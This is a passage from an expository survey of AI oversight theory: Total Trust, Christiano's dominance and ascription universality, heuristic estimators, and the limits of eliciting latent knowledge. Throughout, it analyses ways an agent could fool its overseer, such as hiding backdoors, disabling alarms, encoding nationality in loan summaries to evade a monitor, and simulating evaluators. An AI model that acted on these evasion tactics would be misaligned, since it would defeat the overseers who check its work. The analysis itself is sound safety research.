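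One response, called *New Reflection*, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned that hers were the right ones. This deals with the example above, since an expert who learned that 70% was the right figure could also conclude that *a* was true. But Dorst and colleagues show that it also permits deference to an expert whose actual opinions always favour the false answer. Suppose the expert is 80% confident of *b* when *a* is true, and 80% confident of *a* when *b* is true. If she learned that her opinions were the right ones, she could work out which possibility was real, so someone who starts at 50-50 can defer to her under New Reflection. Yet anyone who let her choose between an even bet of one point on *a* and one on *b* would lose the point every time.

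### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means being willing to let her decide for you. More precisely, whatever the decision, you should expect to do at least as well by acting on her opinions, whatever they turn out to be, as by choosing any option yourself. They show that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

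𝔼[*X* | 𝔼¹[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should also be at least *t*. Applying this to −*X* shows that if her estimate is at most *t*, yours should be too. The modest expert meets both conditions, since learning that her confidence in *a* is at least 70% raises yours to 100%, and learning that it is at most 40% lowers yours to zero. Someone who starts at 50-50 and lets her choose between the two even bets wins every time.

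A choice between two actions, *A* and *B*, shows why Total Trust is enough. Let *X* be the payoff from *A* minus the payoff from *B*. The expert chooses *A* when her estimate of *X* is above zero. In those cases you also expect *A* to do at least as well as *B*, so letting her choose is at least as good as always choosing *B*. By the matching condition, it is also at least as good as always choosing *A*. The full theorem covers any finite number of options.

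The argument in the other direction uses a decision you would refuse to hand over. Suppose that when the expert's estimate of *X* is 10 or more, you expect *X* to be only 6, and that her other possible estimates are all below 9. Offer her a choice between *X* and a certain payment of 9.9. She takes *X* if her estimate is 10 or more, and takes the payment otherwise. Since you expect only 6 when she takes *X*, you would do better to take 9.9 every time, so you should not let her decide.

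You can trust an expert's probabilities for every true-or-false statement and still not want her to choose bets for you. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a condition of that kind would be enough, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample by computer. It has three possibilities, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert might have any of three sets of opinions, and you pass Dorst's earlier test for all of them. A bet pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. You expect to lose 0.26 on it, but the expert expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which opinions she has. She will therefore accept the bet every time, and you would rather she didn't. Rewards, like expected payoffs, are estimates of quantities, so an overseer whom we would trust on every yes-or-no question might still give rewards that we shouldn't trust.

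Total Trust also gives a workable version of the idea that the expert should be more accurate. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert about *X* exactly when you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure, such as squared error, is reasonable in their sense if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed number. Ben can expect Ann's rain forecasts to be more accurate than his, even though he knows that hers will sometimes be worse. But if he expects her probabilities to do better only on squared error, it doesn't follow that he should defer to her in any useful sense.

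### Trust on particular questions

Total Trust, like dominance, requires the expert to know everything you know. If you know that *X* is 1, learning about her estimate cannot lower yours, so she must also be certain that *X* is 1. One way to avoid this requirement is to trust her only on certain questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom you might trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A manager could likewise trust an overseer on questions about the code, even if the overseer knows little about anything else.

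With this restriction, Total Trust is weaker than Reflection even for experts who are completely sure of themselves. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose there are four equally likely cases, and the code is secure in only the first two. The overseer recognises the first and fourth cases, so she is certain that the code is secure in the first and insecure in the fourth. She can't tell the second from the third, and in both she gives a 60% chance that the code is secure. The true figure for those two cases is 50%, so the manager shouldn't adopt the overseer's number.

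Even so, the manager should let the overseer decide whether to release the code. Suppose secure code earns 10 points and insecure code loses 12. Releasing it every time would lose 1 point on average, so without the overseer the manager would hold it back and score 0. The overseer would release it in the first three cases, for an average of (10 + 10 − 12 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2 points. *Local Trust*, a forum post, makes the same point about a forecaster called Alice. She is overconfident when she says 75%, but whatever the payoffs, you would do at least as well by letting her decide as by deciding yourself.

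### Is Total Trust enough for oversight?

Total Trust supports part of the case for using an overseer. If the agent can predict the overseer's estimates and submits whichever action she would rate highest, it does exactly what she would recommend. By the decision theorem, a manager who totally trusts the overseer should expect the result to be at least as good as any single action the manager could have ordered in advance. The manager can totally trust an overseer who is modest, or even somewhat overconfident about the code.

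But 𝔼² doesn't appear in Total Trust. In the second row of the earlier table, the overseer rates every change at 0.6, but only 15 of the 50 changes that the agent rates at 0.3 are secure. If a secure change gains 10 points and an insecure one loses 10, accepting all 100 changes gains 2 points per change on average, so the manager is right to let the overseer accept them instead of rejecting them all. But the 50 that the agent rates at 0.3 lose 4 points each on average. The agent can tell these 50 from the others, and the overseer rewards both kinds equally.

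This can get worse during training. If the changes the agent rates at 0.3 are easier to write, the agent may learn to write only those. A manager who foresaw this would stop trusting the overseer, because she would no longer expect 60% of the changes rated 0.6 to be secure, while a manager who didn't foresee it would mistakenly keep trusting the overseer. Total Trust would therefore have to apply to the work the agent will choose to submit, which is much harder to judge than an ordinary sample.

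A natural compromise is to keep the threshold but let the manager learn about the agent as well:

𝔼[*X* | 𝔼¹[*X*] ≥ *t*, Φ(𝔼²)] ≥ *t*.

This would rule out the second row of the table, because learning that the agent's estimate is 0.3 would bring the manager's estimate below 0.6. It would still allow modest overseers. It would come closer than Total Trust alone to what informed oversight needs, but it would be weaker than dominance, which requires the manager to adopt the overseer's exact estimate.

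### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Dominance and Total Trust both begin with someone who trusts the expert. Later work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for signs of a good estimator that don't depend on an outside judge. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Unless an argument shows a connection between two quantities, the estimator treats them as unrelated, so that the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values.

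*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. 𝔾(*Y* | Π) denotes its estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π. In the paper's main example, *Y* is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the 20 numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct answer.

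The estimator should not be able to tell in advance which way the next proof will move it. The paper calls this *iterated estimation*:

𝔾(𝔾(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = 𝔾(*Y* | Π′),

where Π contains every argument in Π′ and possibly more. After the first proof, its best guess about what it will say after the second should be 90.5, which is what it says now. This is modelled on the law of iterated expectations, which also explained why a reward from a better-informed overseer works for ideal Bayesians.

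A related condition, *error orthogonality*, says that the estimator's errors should not be predictable from its other estimates:

𝔾((*Y* − 𝔾(*Y* | Π)) · 𝔾(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π includes all the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂. If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of *X* to the estimate of *Y* would give a better estimate of *Y*.

Dominance can take a similar form. If 1_Φ is 1 when Φ is true and 0 when it is false, Christiano's formula becomes

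𝔼[(*X* − 𝔼¹[*X*]) · 1_Φ] = 0.

In other words, the manager can't predict the overseer's errors from anything nice she could learn about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs. Error orthogonality replaces the manager and the overseer with one estimator at different stages of its knowledge. Its requirement that Π include Π₂ corresponds to the rule that the overseer must know everything the manager knows. Without this requirement, an estimator that has seen the first digit could predict that an estimate made without that digit will be 0.5 too low.

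An estimator can meet these conditions without being any good. Christiano and colleagues point out that it could treat them as a special case, returning its current estimate whenever the question was about its own later one. It could also be consistently wrong. An estimator that assumed every unknown digit was 9 would start at 180 and expect to stay at 180 after seeing the next proof, so it would satisfy iterated estimation here, although the correct answer is 78. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest of them involves the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

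They therefore tried an external test, called *accuracy*, which checks whether the estimator's errors have any pattern across a large collection of similar problems. Suppose each problem is to find 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent random numbers that average zero. An estimator that always answers 3*c*₂ is right on average, but its error is always 2*c*₁, so anyone who knows *c*₁ can correct it.

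Accuracy was hard to achieve in two apparently simple problems. One was to estimate the average product of several related random variables. Even combining two basic estimates into an accurate one by a weighted sum was #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

The other problem was estimating a matrix's *permanent*. To calculate the permanent, you choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the results for every choice. The researchers could combine three simple estimates accurately using linear regression. But the combined estimate is negative for a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. They found a more natural formula that avoids negative answers for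 such matrices, but it isn't accurate in their sense.

The test also depends on the collection of problems used, and they saw no principled way to choose one. They concluded that accuracy could not adequately replace the other two conditions, and they had no alternative that satisfied them.

A good heuristic estimator might help an overseer detect when an AI system is doing well for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a financial assistant scores well in training because it makes good decisions, but later scores well because it runs a money-laundering scheme that the scoring doesn't detect. An estimator that had only the arguments explaining the training performance would predict a poor score in the later case. The gap between that prediction and the actual score would be a warning, even if nobody understood the scheme. ARC has since worked on using a problem's structure to estimate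 quantities as efficiently as random sampling can, and reports fairly general methods for some kinds of problem.

One obstacle is that someone may choose the arguments in order to mislead. Suppose a sum has positive terms totalling 40 and negative terms totalling −45, and an argument gives the correct value of every positive term but omits the negative ones. An estimator that relies on this argument might answer 40 when the sum is −5. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator itself must detect the omission or whether a separate measure of argument quality should penalise it. An overseer who relies on the agent's arguments has the same problem, because she may be misled even if every statement she checks is true.

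## Which beliefs count, and which computation the overseer must match

To compare the overseer's beliefs with the agent's, the manager needs a way to say what each believes. A rule for attributing beliefs to a computation is called an *ascription*. *Towards formalizing universality* uses the simplest ascription for the overseer, which is to ask her and take her answer as her belief. This suits an overseer because her answers set the reward, so anything she knows but leaves out of her answers doesn't affect the reward.

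### Why asking the agent is not enough

The same rule fails for an agent that may hide what it knows. Suppose the agent's choice of code depends on the fault in the library, but it denies knowing of any problem when the overseer asks. If we took the denial as its belief, an overseer who had never heard of the fault could still count as better informed, and an agent that concealed more would be easier to dominate.

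Training the agent to answer honestly may not solve this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training which depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If she labels 10,000 samples without a mistake, a capable agent that reports its own beliefs will match every label, and so will one that predicts what she would say, which they call an *evaluation simulator*. The two differ only later, on a sample whose flaw is too subtle for her to notice, which the honest agent labels "incorrect" and the simulator labels "correct".

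Mistakes during training make things worse if the agent can learn to predict them. If the engineer had mislabelled 50 samples in a predictable way, the simulator would still score 10,000 but the honest agent only 9,950, so training would favour the simulator.

The theorem for perfect feedback shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that training does not favor one agent over another that performs equally well, so it does not rule out methods that inspect an agent's internal workings.

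Asking follow-up questions doesn't remove the difficulty either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think questioning is often enough to establish what a language model believes, if its answers stay consistent when the questioner rephrases the questions. But a model that is keeping up a lie can also answer consistently.

Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate the beliefs that *any* reasonable ascription would attribute to the agent. He writes *A*[*C*] for the overseer matched to a computation *C*, and calls the family of overseers *ascription universal* if *A*[*C*] meets this requirement for every *C*. The overseer has to vary with *C* because any fixed overseer would fail the requirement for some sufficiently sophisticated computations. The ascriptions are hypothetical, and nobody has to be able to carry them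 out on a real system.

### Ways of ascribing beliefs

The most direct way to ascribe beliefs to a computation is to use its answers. We can take the answers at face value or ask what beliefs about hidden facts would explain them. For example, if an agent denies knowing a password but correctly says that it has 11 characters and ends in a digit, the best explanation may be that it knows the password.

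We can also treat a computation's choices as attempts to achieve something. For example, we can assume a chess program is trying to win, and work out what it would have to believe for its move in a given position to make sense. If it gives up its queen, perhaps it believes the sacrifice leads to checkmate. Its play over many games might suggest more general beliefs, such as how many turns it is worth using to win a pawn. But if we assume instead that the program is trying to play like a human, we can infer from the same moves what it believes a human would do.

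Another approach is to look at which facts a computation's behaviour depends on. Christiano's example is a program that outputs 1 for the prime number 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number had been composite. We can say that this program "knows" that 113,327 is prime. Dependence is easier to define for the library in the login example, which could have been different, than for a number that could never have been composite. Christiano isn't sure that the mathematical case can be made precise.

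Finally, we can ascribe beliefs to part of a computation, or to its behaviour under particular conditions. If one component arranges data in memory so that a program runs quickly, we can ascribe beliefs to that component about how the program will use the data. If a system answers the same questions differently in Spanish and English, we can ascribe to it a separate set of beliefs for each language.

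Splitting beliefs by condition avoids some hard questions about language models. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to admit that it wasn't. When they gave it a fictional role, such as a secret service agent guarding a bunker, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They suspect that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie. Under Christiano's condition the overseer wouldn't need to settle this, because she would have to dominate the beliefs ascribed to the model both with the prompt and without it.

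### When the ascription does the work

Christiano does not define "reasonable" exactly, but his guiding idea is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. Suppose a chess program picks its moves at random. An observer who assumes that it is trying to win could use a powerful chess engine to find the best justification for each move, and might conclude that the program had foreseen a checkmate 12 moves ahead, when only the engine had found it.

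A program that always answers "yes" is a simpler example of the same problem. It answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would also answer "yes" if asked whether the theorem is false. Given 100 mathematical questions, half of which have the answer "yes", it gets 50 right. If someone ascribing beliefs to the program first rewords each question so that the correct answer is "yes", the program appears to get all 100 right, but only because that person already knew the answers. An overseer who had to match these beliefs would need to match that person's knowledge instead of the program's.

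Attributing arbitrary beliefs to a program does much less harm. A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that you could say it does, or say it has fixed beliefs about what pleases God, because such beliefs don't make the algorithm harder to dominate. For example, it is an open question whether P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Suppose one program always prints that P = NP and another always prints that P ≠ NP. One is right, but neither computes anything that bears on the question. Learning what they print should not change an overseer's estimate of whether P = NP, so the overseer can dominate both without knowing the answer.

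A belief is hard to dominate when the computation has done something that makes the belief likely to be accurate. Even a very simple program can do this. For example, a program might generate random strings of symbols and print a theorem whenever a proof checker accepts a string as its proof. The program has no mathematical insight, but if it prints a theorem, the manager should be almost certain that the theorem is true, and the overseer has to be almost certain too.

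Philosophers have a reason to be stricter about what counts as a believer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes pure interpretationism, the view that anything we can interpret as having beliefs does have them. Some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Daniel Dennett and others avoid this by allowing such interpretations only when they explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. That restriction could leave out too much for oversight, because an overseer needs the results of the security scanner in the earlier example even if the scanner does not count as a believer in Dennett's sense.

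It can be hard to tell whether a program has a particular belief. Suppose a program predicts what will happen in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in it. The simulation may contain information about Alice's mood, but extracting it requires a theory of how atoms make up people and how people's bodies reveal their moods. It is unclear how much of that theory an ascription can supply before the ascription, rather than the program, is working out Alice's mood. Christiano acknowledges the uncertainty and assumes that some reasonable ascription would give the program beliefs about Alice and Bob.

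### Whether behaviour can reveal beliefs

Stuart Armstrong objected, in a comment on Christiano's post, that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without adding assumptions about how rational it is. He was relying on an earlier result about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. We see only her behaviour, *p*(*R*). If someone chooses tea over coffee every morning, at least three explanations fit:

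- She prefers tea and is good at getting what she wants.
- She prefers coffee and reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants.
- She would choose tea whatever she wanted.

Watching her for another thousand mornings would not help, since all three explanations predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The explanation that reverses both her preferences and her planning is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler, because a realistic account has to describe all her biases. They conclude that we need "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

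Their theorem is about preferences, but beliefs are closely analogous. A chess program that sacrifices its queen may want to win and believe that the sacrifice wins, or want to lose and believe that the sacrifice loses. Armstrong therefore said that Christiano's procedure was "prescribing" beliefs rather than ascribing them. In *preferences as an instinctive stance* (2019), Armstrong similarly regards preferences as an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not as a fact about the world.

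Christiano told another commenter that his position doesn't depend on whether there is a fact about what a system believes. The overseer has to dominate the system's beliefs under every reasonable way of ascribing them, so nobody has to decide which way is correct. He expects many of these ascriptions to be rather crazy, but thinks the crazier ones will be easier to compete with.

The chess example supports him. If we assume that the program wants to win, we put its confidence that the sacrifice wins at 0.9, and if we assume that it wants to lose, we put it at 0.1. If the two ascriptions always mirror each other, anyone who knows the beliefs under one can work out the beliefs under the other, so an overseer who dominates one set of beliefs also dominates the other.

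Even so, somebody has to decide which ascriptions are reasonable, and observation can't settle that either. Christiano calls this decision the most informal step in his definition and relies on examples to show what he means. If an agent's knowledge of a backdoor shows up only in a pattern of internal activity, and none of the ascriptions we accept takes account of that pattern, the overseer could pass the test without knowing about the backdoor. His approach still needs assumptions, but they are weaker than those needed to pick out one true set of beliefs. We can safely include useless ascriptions, as long as we don't leave out one that would have revealed something important.

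### The lookup table

Evan Hubinger, in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), defines the condition slightly differently. He calls a system ascription universal if, from our point of view, what it explicitly claims to believe contains as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This compares a system with itself, whereas Christiano compares an overseer with other computations. Christiano replied that Hubinger's version was probably better in the long run, though a little harder to use in his own arguments. He added that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, used the term *belief closure* for a similar property.

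A system that secretly works out how to deceive its programmers fails Hubinger's test, because examining its hidden reasoning reveals something that its statements don't. But suppose someone records the system's output for every possible input in a table, then replaces the system with the table. For example, the original system might respond to each of 10,000 coding requests by searching for insecure code that the overseer will rate above 9. The table returns the same 10,000 pieces of insecure code, but it only looks up the one for each request. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the table by examining its internal reasoning will find no plan to deceive anyone, and may conclude that the table is safe.

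Nobody expects a real AI system to be a giant lookup table, but Hubinger worries that training could have a similar effect, producing an agent that does no search itself but behaves dangerously because of the search that produced it. He thinks this could happen through *distillation*, in which one system learns to reproduce another's behaviour. Amplification relies on distillation whenever the agent learns to predict its amplified overseer's answers.

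Smith and colleagues discuss a similar question about a real model. One copy of the model summarises loan applications, and another uses the summaries to decide who gets a loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got the information past the monitor. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model plans to conceal what it is doing or has only acquired a habit of criticising some applicants, but they think a habit is more likely. They make a similar point about image generators trained to compete against a network that detects fakes. Training shapes such a generator to fool the network without the generator deciding to deceive it.

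Christiano replied to Hubinger that the table is easy to dominate and that we should look at the process that produced it. That process searched for code that would mislead the overseer. To dominate the search, she would have to know what it discovered, including which pieces of code are insecure. Similarly, an overseer who dominated the loan model's training would know that critical summaries convey nationality, whether or not the finished model intends them to.

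Training can also give us a reason to trust a program we don't understand. Suppose a search tries many simple programs and keeps one that correctly labels 9,900 of 10,000 photographs. If the manager saw that program without knowing where it came from, she would have little reason to trust what it "believes" about a new photograph. Once she knows about the search, she should expect those beliefs to be fairly accurate, and the overseer can't ignore them just because the program is hard to understand.

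Including the training process is easy in a definition but may be difficult in practice. Hubinger points out that making everything inside a finished system transparent might not be enough unless researchers could also make the process that trained it transparent.

### Selecting from many candidates

Developers also choose between agents, and their choices can undermine a judgement that was reasonable about each agent separately. Suppose they train 1,000 candidates, and the manager thinks each has a 0.1% chance of fooling the overseer. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

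1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 100 candidates the overall risk would be about 10%, and with 10,000 it would be more than 99.99%. To keep the overall risk at 0.1% with 1,000 candidates, the chance for each one would have to be about one in a million.

If the developers pick one of the 1,000 candidates at random, the chance that it fools the overseer is still 0.1%. If they instead pick the candidate she rates most highly, and candidates that fool her always get higher ratings than those that don't, the chance that the chosen agent has fooled her is also about 63%. That figure assumes the candidates are independent, but they may share weaknesses, for example because they all learned from the same data. In the extreme case where they all fool her or none does, the risk stays at 0.1%. But training can also be more dangerous than drawing candidates at random, because it repeatedly adjusts an agent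 towards whatever she has rated highly.

Christiano accepts that selecting from many computations may turn up one that tricks the overseer. He therefore treats the whole process, including the selection, as the computation she must dominate. This is necessary because, if *C* is a single candidate, his formula doesn't cover the case where the manager learns that the candidate beat 999 others. When *C* is the whole process, its beliefs can include which candidate won and why, and the overseer has to take them into account.

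Selection can also happen inside a computation without anyone designing it. Christiano gives the example of a very large group of people in which some ideas spread more successfully than others. He would like a universal overseer to dominate any beliefs that emerge this way, which is one reason he gives for not restricting his definition to programs found by deliberate search.

This makes the condition much harder to meet. Christiano is mainly interested in overseers that are only slightly more powerful than the computation they must dominate. Training 1,000 candidates may take millions of times as much computation as running the winner once, so an overseer slightly more powerful than the winner could fall far short of meeting the condition.

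## From expected superiority to a claim about deception

Dominance compares two sets of beliefs, but developers need a conclusion about what the agent will do. The reward links those beliefs to the agent's behavior. If the overseer's estimates determine the agent's reward, and we trust those estimates whatever we learn about the agent's beliefs, then we should expect good results from an agent that picks the action with the highest reward.

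Christiano illustrates the problem with an agent that defends a computer network. Its overseer gives it a high reward whenever she concludes that nobody attacked, so the agent searches for actions that will lead her to that conclusion. It could stop the attackers, but it could also disable the alarms that would have alerted her to them.

### The derivation

As before, *V*(*a*) is the real worth of an action and *R*(*a*) is the reward for it. 𝔼, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the beliefs of the manager, the overseer and the agent, and we take the manager's viewpoint. The agent chooses between two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂.

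1. The overseer rewards each action with her estimate of its worth, so *R*(*a*) = 𝔼¹[*V*(*a*)].
2. The agent chooses *a*₁ only if it earns more, so *R*(*a*₁) > *R*(*a*₂).
3. The manager learns Φ, the fact that the agent chose *a*₁. She may not know either reward, but she knows which was higher, so 𝔼[*R*(*a*₁) | Φ] > 𝔼[*R*(*a*₂) | Φ].
4. By dominance, the reward she expects for each action equals the worth she expects it to have, so 𝔼[*V*(*a*₁) | Φ] > 𝔼[*V*(*a*₂) | Φ].

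The manager therefore also expects *a*₁ to be the better action. For example, suppose *a*₁ installs a new firewall and *a*₂ leaves the old one in place. If the agent chooses the new firewall, the manager thinks two cases are equally likely: the new firewall's reward is 8 and the old one's is 5, or the new one's is 6 and the old one's is 4. She then expects a reward of 7 from the new firewall and 4.5 from the old one.

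For a choice between two actions, Total Trust would be enough for the argument so far. Dominance adds something when Φ also includes what the agent believes. Suppose the manager learns that the agent disabled the alarms, that the overseer values this at 9 and that the agent's own estimate is −20. If the overseer dominates the agent from her viewpoint, she must expect the action to be worth 9, not something close to −20. A manager who accepts dominance must therefore believe either that such a conflict won't arise, because the overseer will also arrive at −20, or that the agent has no good grounds for its estimate.

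jessicat's earlier condition, that the agent can't predict which way the overseer's estimate is wrong, takes the agent's viewpoint instead of the manager's. The two conditions differ when the agent has silly beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that programs with an even number of lines are more secure. It then thinks it can predict the overseer's errors, so jessicat's condition fails. But the manager knows that the number of lines has nothing to do with security, so this belief doesn't change her estimate, and the overseer can still dominate the agent.

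### What the derivation assumes

Step 1 assumes an aligned overseer. Dominance concerns only her beliefs, so even a perfectly informed overseer could reward the wrong thing. If she privately wants the attackers to get in, or if her bonus depends on how few alarms go off, she may know that disabling the alarms is worth −20 and still give it a reward of 9.

Step 2 assumes that training produces an agent that maximises the reward. The agent only has to make the choices that earn the most reward, whether or not it wants the reward. If it sometimes accepts a reward up to 0.5 below the best available, the same steps show that the manager should expect its choice to be worth at most 0.5 less than the alternative. But this requires the 0.5 limit to hold for every choice, and training usually gives evidence only about the average.

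Step 2 also assumes that the agent's situation doesn't change after training. During training, the overseer scores the agent's actions and the training algorithm corrects the agent. Once deployed, the agent may meet cases unlike any it trained on, and there may be no overseer to score its actions. The derivation applies to those cases only if the agent still chooses the action the overseer would have rewarded most.

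Step 4 applies dominance to the fact that the agent chose *a*₁, so this fact must be a "nice" property of the two sets of beliefs. If the agent always takes the better-paid action, its choice means that the overseer's estimate is higher for *a*₁ than for *a*₂. That statement is simple, and it is open because two entries in the table of her beliefs, read to enough decimal places, will prove it. A statement that allowed for ties, "at least as high", would not be open. The argument extends to any finite list of actions, since the manager can compare the chosen action with each of the others. With infinitely many actions, proving that the chosen one pays best might take infinitely many entries.

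The agent's beliefs might not determine its choice. If it settles close calls by tossing a coin, for example, the same beliefs can lead to either action. Quantities that depend on the overseer's own estimate are again a problem. A public security warning, for instance, may be useful only if she approves of it strongly enough for people to act on it. To avoid this kind of dependence, the derivation compares two particular actions instead of asking about "whatever the agent chooses", whose value would depend on the agent's beliefs.

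### Two ways to trick an overseer

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* asked Christiano how an agent might try to trick the overseer and how dominance would stop it. Christiano gave two examples, which he called caricatures.

In the first, the agent proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor that would let an attacker take it over. Christiano answers that if the backdoor will really work, the overseer will know about it. Suppose a sound design is worth 10 and a design with a working backdoor is worth −90. The agent's choice of circuits implies that it is 95% confident that its backdoor works, and the manager thinks that an agent with this much confidence is right 95 times in 100. On learning the agent's estimate, she puts the chance of a working backdoor at 0.95. By dominance, she must expect the overseer's estimate to be 0.95 as well. The overseer then values the design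 at

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85,

and an agent that wants a high reward will submit something else.

Christiano's answer goes slightly further than his definition allows. It describes what the overseer will know if the backdoor works, but the formula gives only what the manager expects the overseer to know. If the manager wrongly thinks that the agent's confidence means nothing, she will expect the design to be safe. An overseer who has never noticed the backdoor may then still dominate the agent from the manager's viewpoint.

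In the second example, the agent's plan exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning. She might overlook some kind of consequence, be too optimistic about some kinds of activity, or treat two quantities that differ in important ways as the same. The network overseer would make the last of these mistakes if she treated "no alarm went off" as "nobody got in". Suppose she would give 9 to a plan that silences the alarms, and the agent predicts the plan is really worth 2. Christiano answers that the overseer will know about the flaw too, so if she still reasons that way, she in some sense endorses it.

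Dominance requires the overseer's estimate to correct for her bias, and knowing about a bias isn't always enough to correct it. Someone who knows that she underestimates how long projects take may go on underestimating. If the overseer knew about her habit and still gave 9, a manager who trusted the agent's prediction would expect the estimate to be 7 points too high, and dominance would fail. Christiano's idea of endorsement fits cases where the manager agrees with the overseer. For example, the agent might regard the overseer's preference for simple designs as a bias, while the manager thinks that simple designs are safer. An agent that exploits this preference submits the simple designs that the manager wants.

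### What it means not to expect success

The same commenter asked whether "we don't expect the agent to succeed" means that its chance of success is below one half. Christiano replied that he meant the agent has no expected advantage in finding attacks that the overseer misses. If the agent is up to something and the overseer can't tell, the fact that it is up to something "provides no evidence about whether something bad is about to happen".

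Suppose the overseer gives each of 1,000 designs a 2% chance of having a working backdoor. The manager expects about 20 of them to have one. She then learns that the agent tried to hide a backdoor in 500 of the designs and worked honestly on the others. If the overseer dominates the agent, the manager still expects about 10 backdoors in each group, because she thinks the overseer has already taken into account everything useful that the agent knows.

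Christiano calls this much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. If the overseer missed 2% of backdoors, an agent that could identify them would use only those. From the manager's viewpoint, dominance rules this out, because the agent's beliefs can't help her find a group of designs in which backdoors are more common than the overseer estimates.

Under dominance, the 20 expected backdoors can still occur, but the reward accounts for them. If a takeover would lose 10,000 points, a design with a 2% chance of one is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −190.2 to the overseer. The agent would get a higher reward by submitting a less ambitious design with a much smaller risk.

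Even so, the agent may succeed. It can get what Christiano calls "epistemically lucky" by making an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right. For example, it might build a backdoor that works only if a certain mathematical conjecture is true. If the manager and the overseer both give the conjecture a 1 in 100,000 chance, and nothing the agent has done gives them a reason to raise that estimate, they will both expect the backdoor to fail. If the conjecture is true, the backdoor will work, as anyone who knew it was true could have predicted, and the manager's reasonable expectation won't prevent the takeover. Training many agents makes such luck more likely, which is why Christiano applies the condition to the whole selection process.

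Given what she knows, the manager therefore doesn't expect the agent's extra knowledge or bad intentions to make its work worse than the overseer's estimate. This doesn't imply that the agent can't deceive the overseer, or even that someone who knows more than the manager would consider deception unlikely.

### Whether this is enough

Christiano thinks this conclusion should be good enough, because the worry about deception depends on the agent knowing something its overseer doesn't, and anyone who believes that the overseer dominates the agent no longer accepts that it does. He adds that people should keep looking for other reasons to expect harm.

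Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who tried to make Christiano's definition easier to follow, at first took this to mean that a risk doesn't matter if people can't see it, even when they could have seen it by being smarter or more thorough. He disagreed "wholeheartedly" with that idea. For example, a backdoor in a computer is just as dangerous when the manager has never read about backdoors and so has no reason to expect one.

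Evan Hubinger replied that the manager must fail to see a risk whatever finite information she receives about the beliefs of the overseer and the agent, which requires much more than failing to see one now. If looking at the agent's beliefs would alarm her, dominance already fails, even if she hasn't looked.

"There is some request for which the agent would write code that it believes to be insecure" is an open property, since a single example proves it, but its negation isn't open, because no finite number of examples proves it. Under the rule about nice properties, the manager's trust must therefore hold even after a danger is discovered, but she doesn't need a proof that there is no danger for the condition to apply.

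Shimi accepted that the idea was no longer "trivially wrong", but he wasn't sure it was enough, because so much depends on the viewpoint. A manager can read all the relevant information and misunderstand it. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and the agent puts it at 97%. The manager learns both figures but believes the agent's estimates on such questions are no better than guesses, so she stays at 1%. If the agent is right 97 times in 100, she is badly mistaken, yet she has met the condition. A record of how often the agent had been right would correct her, but that record is also evidence about the world, and Φ covers only the two sets of beliefs.

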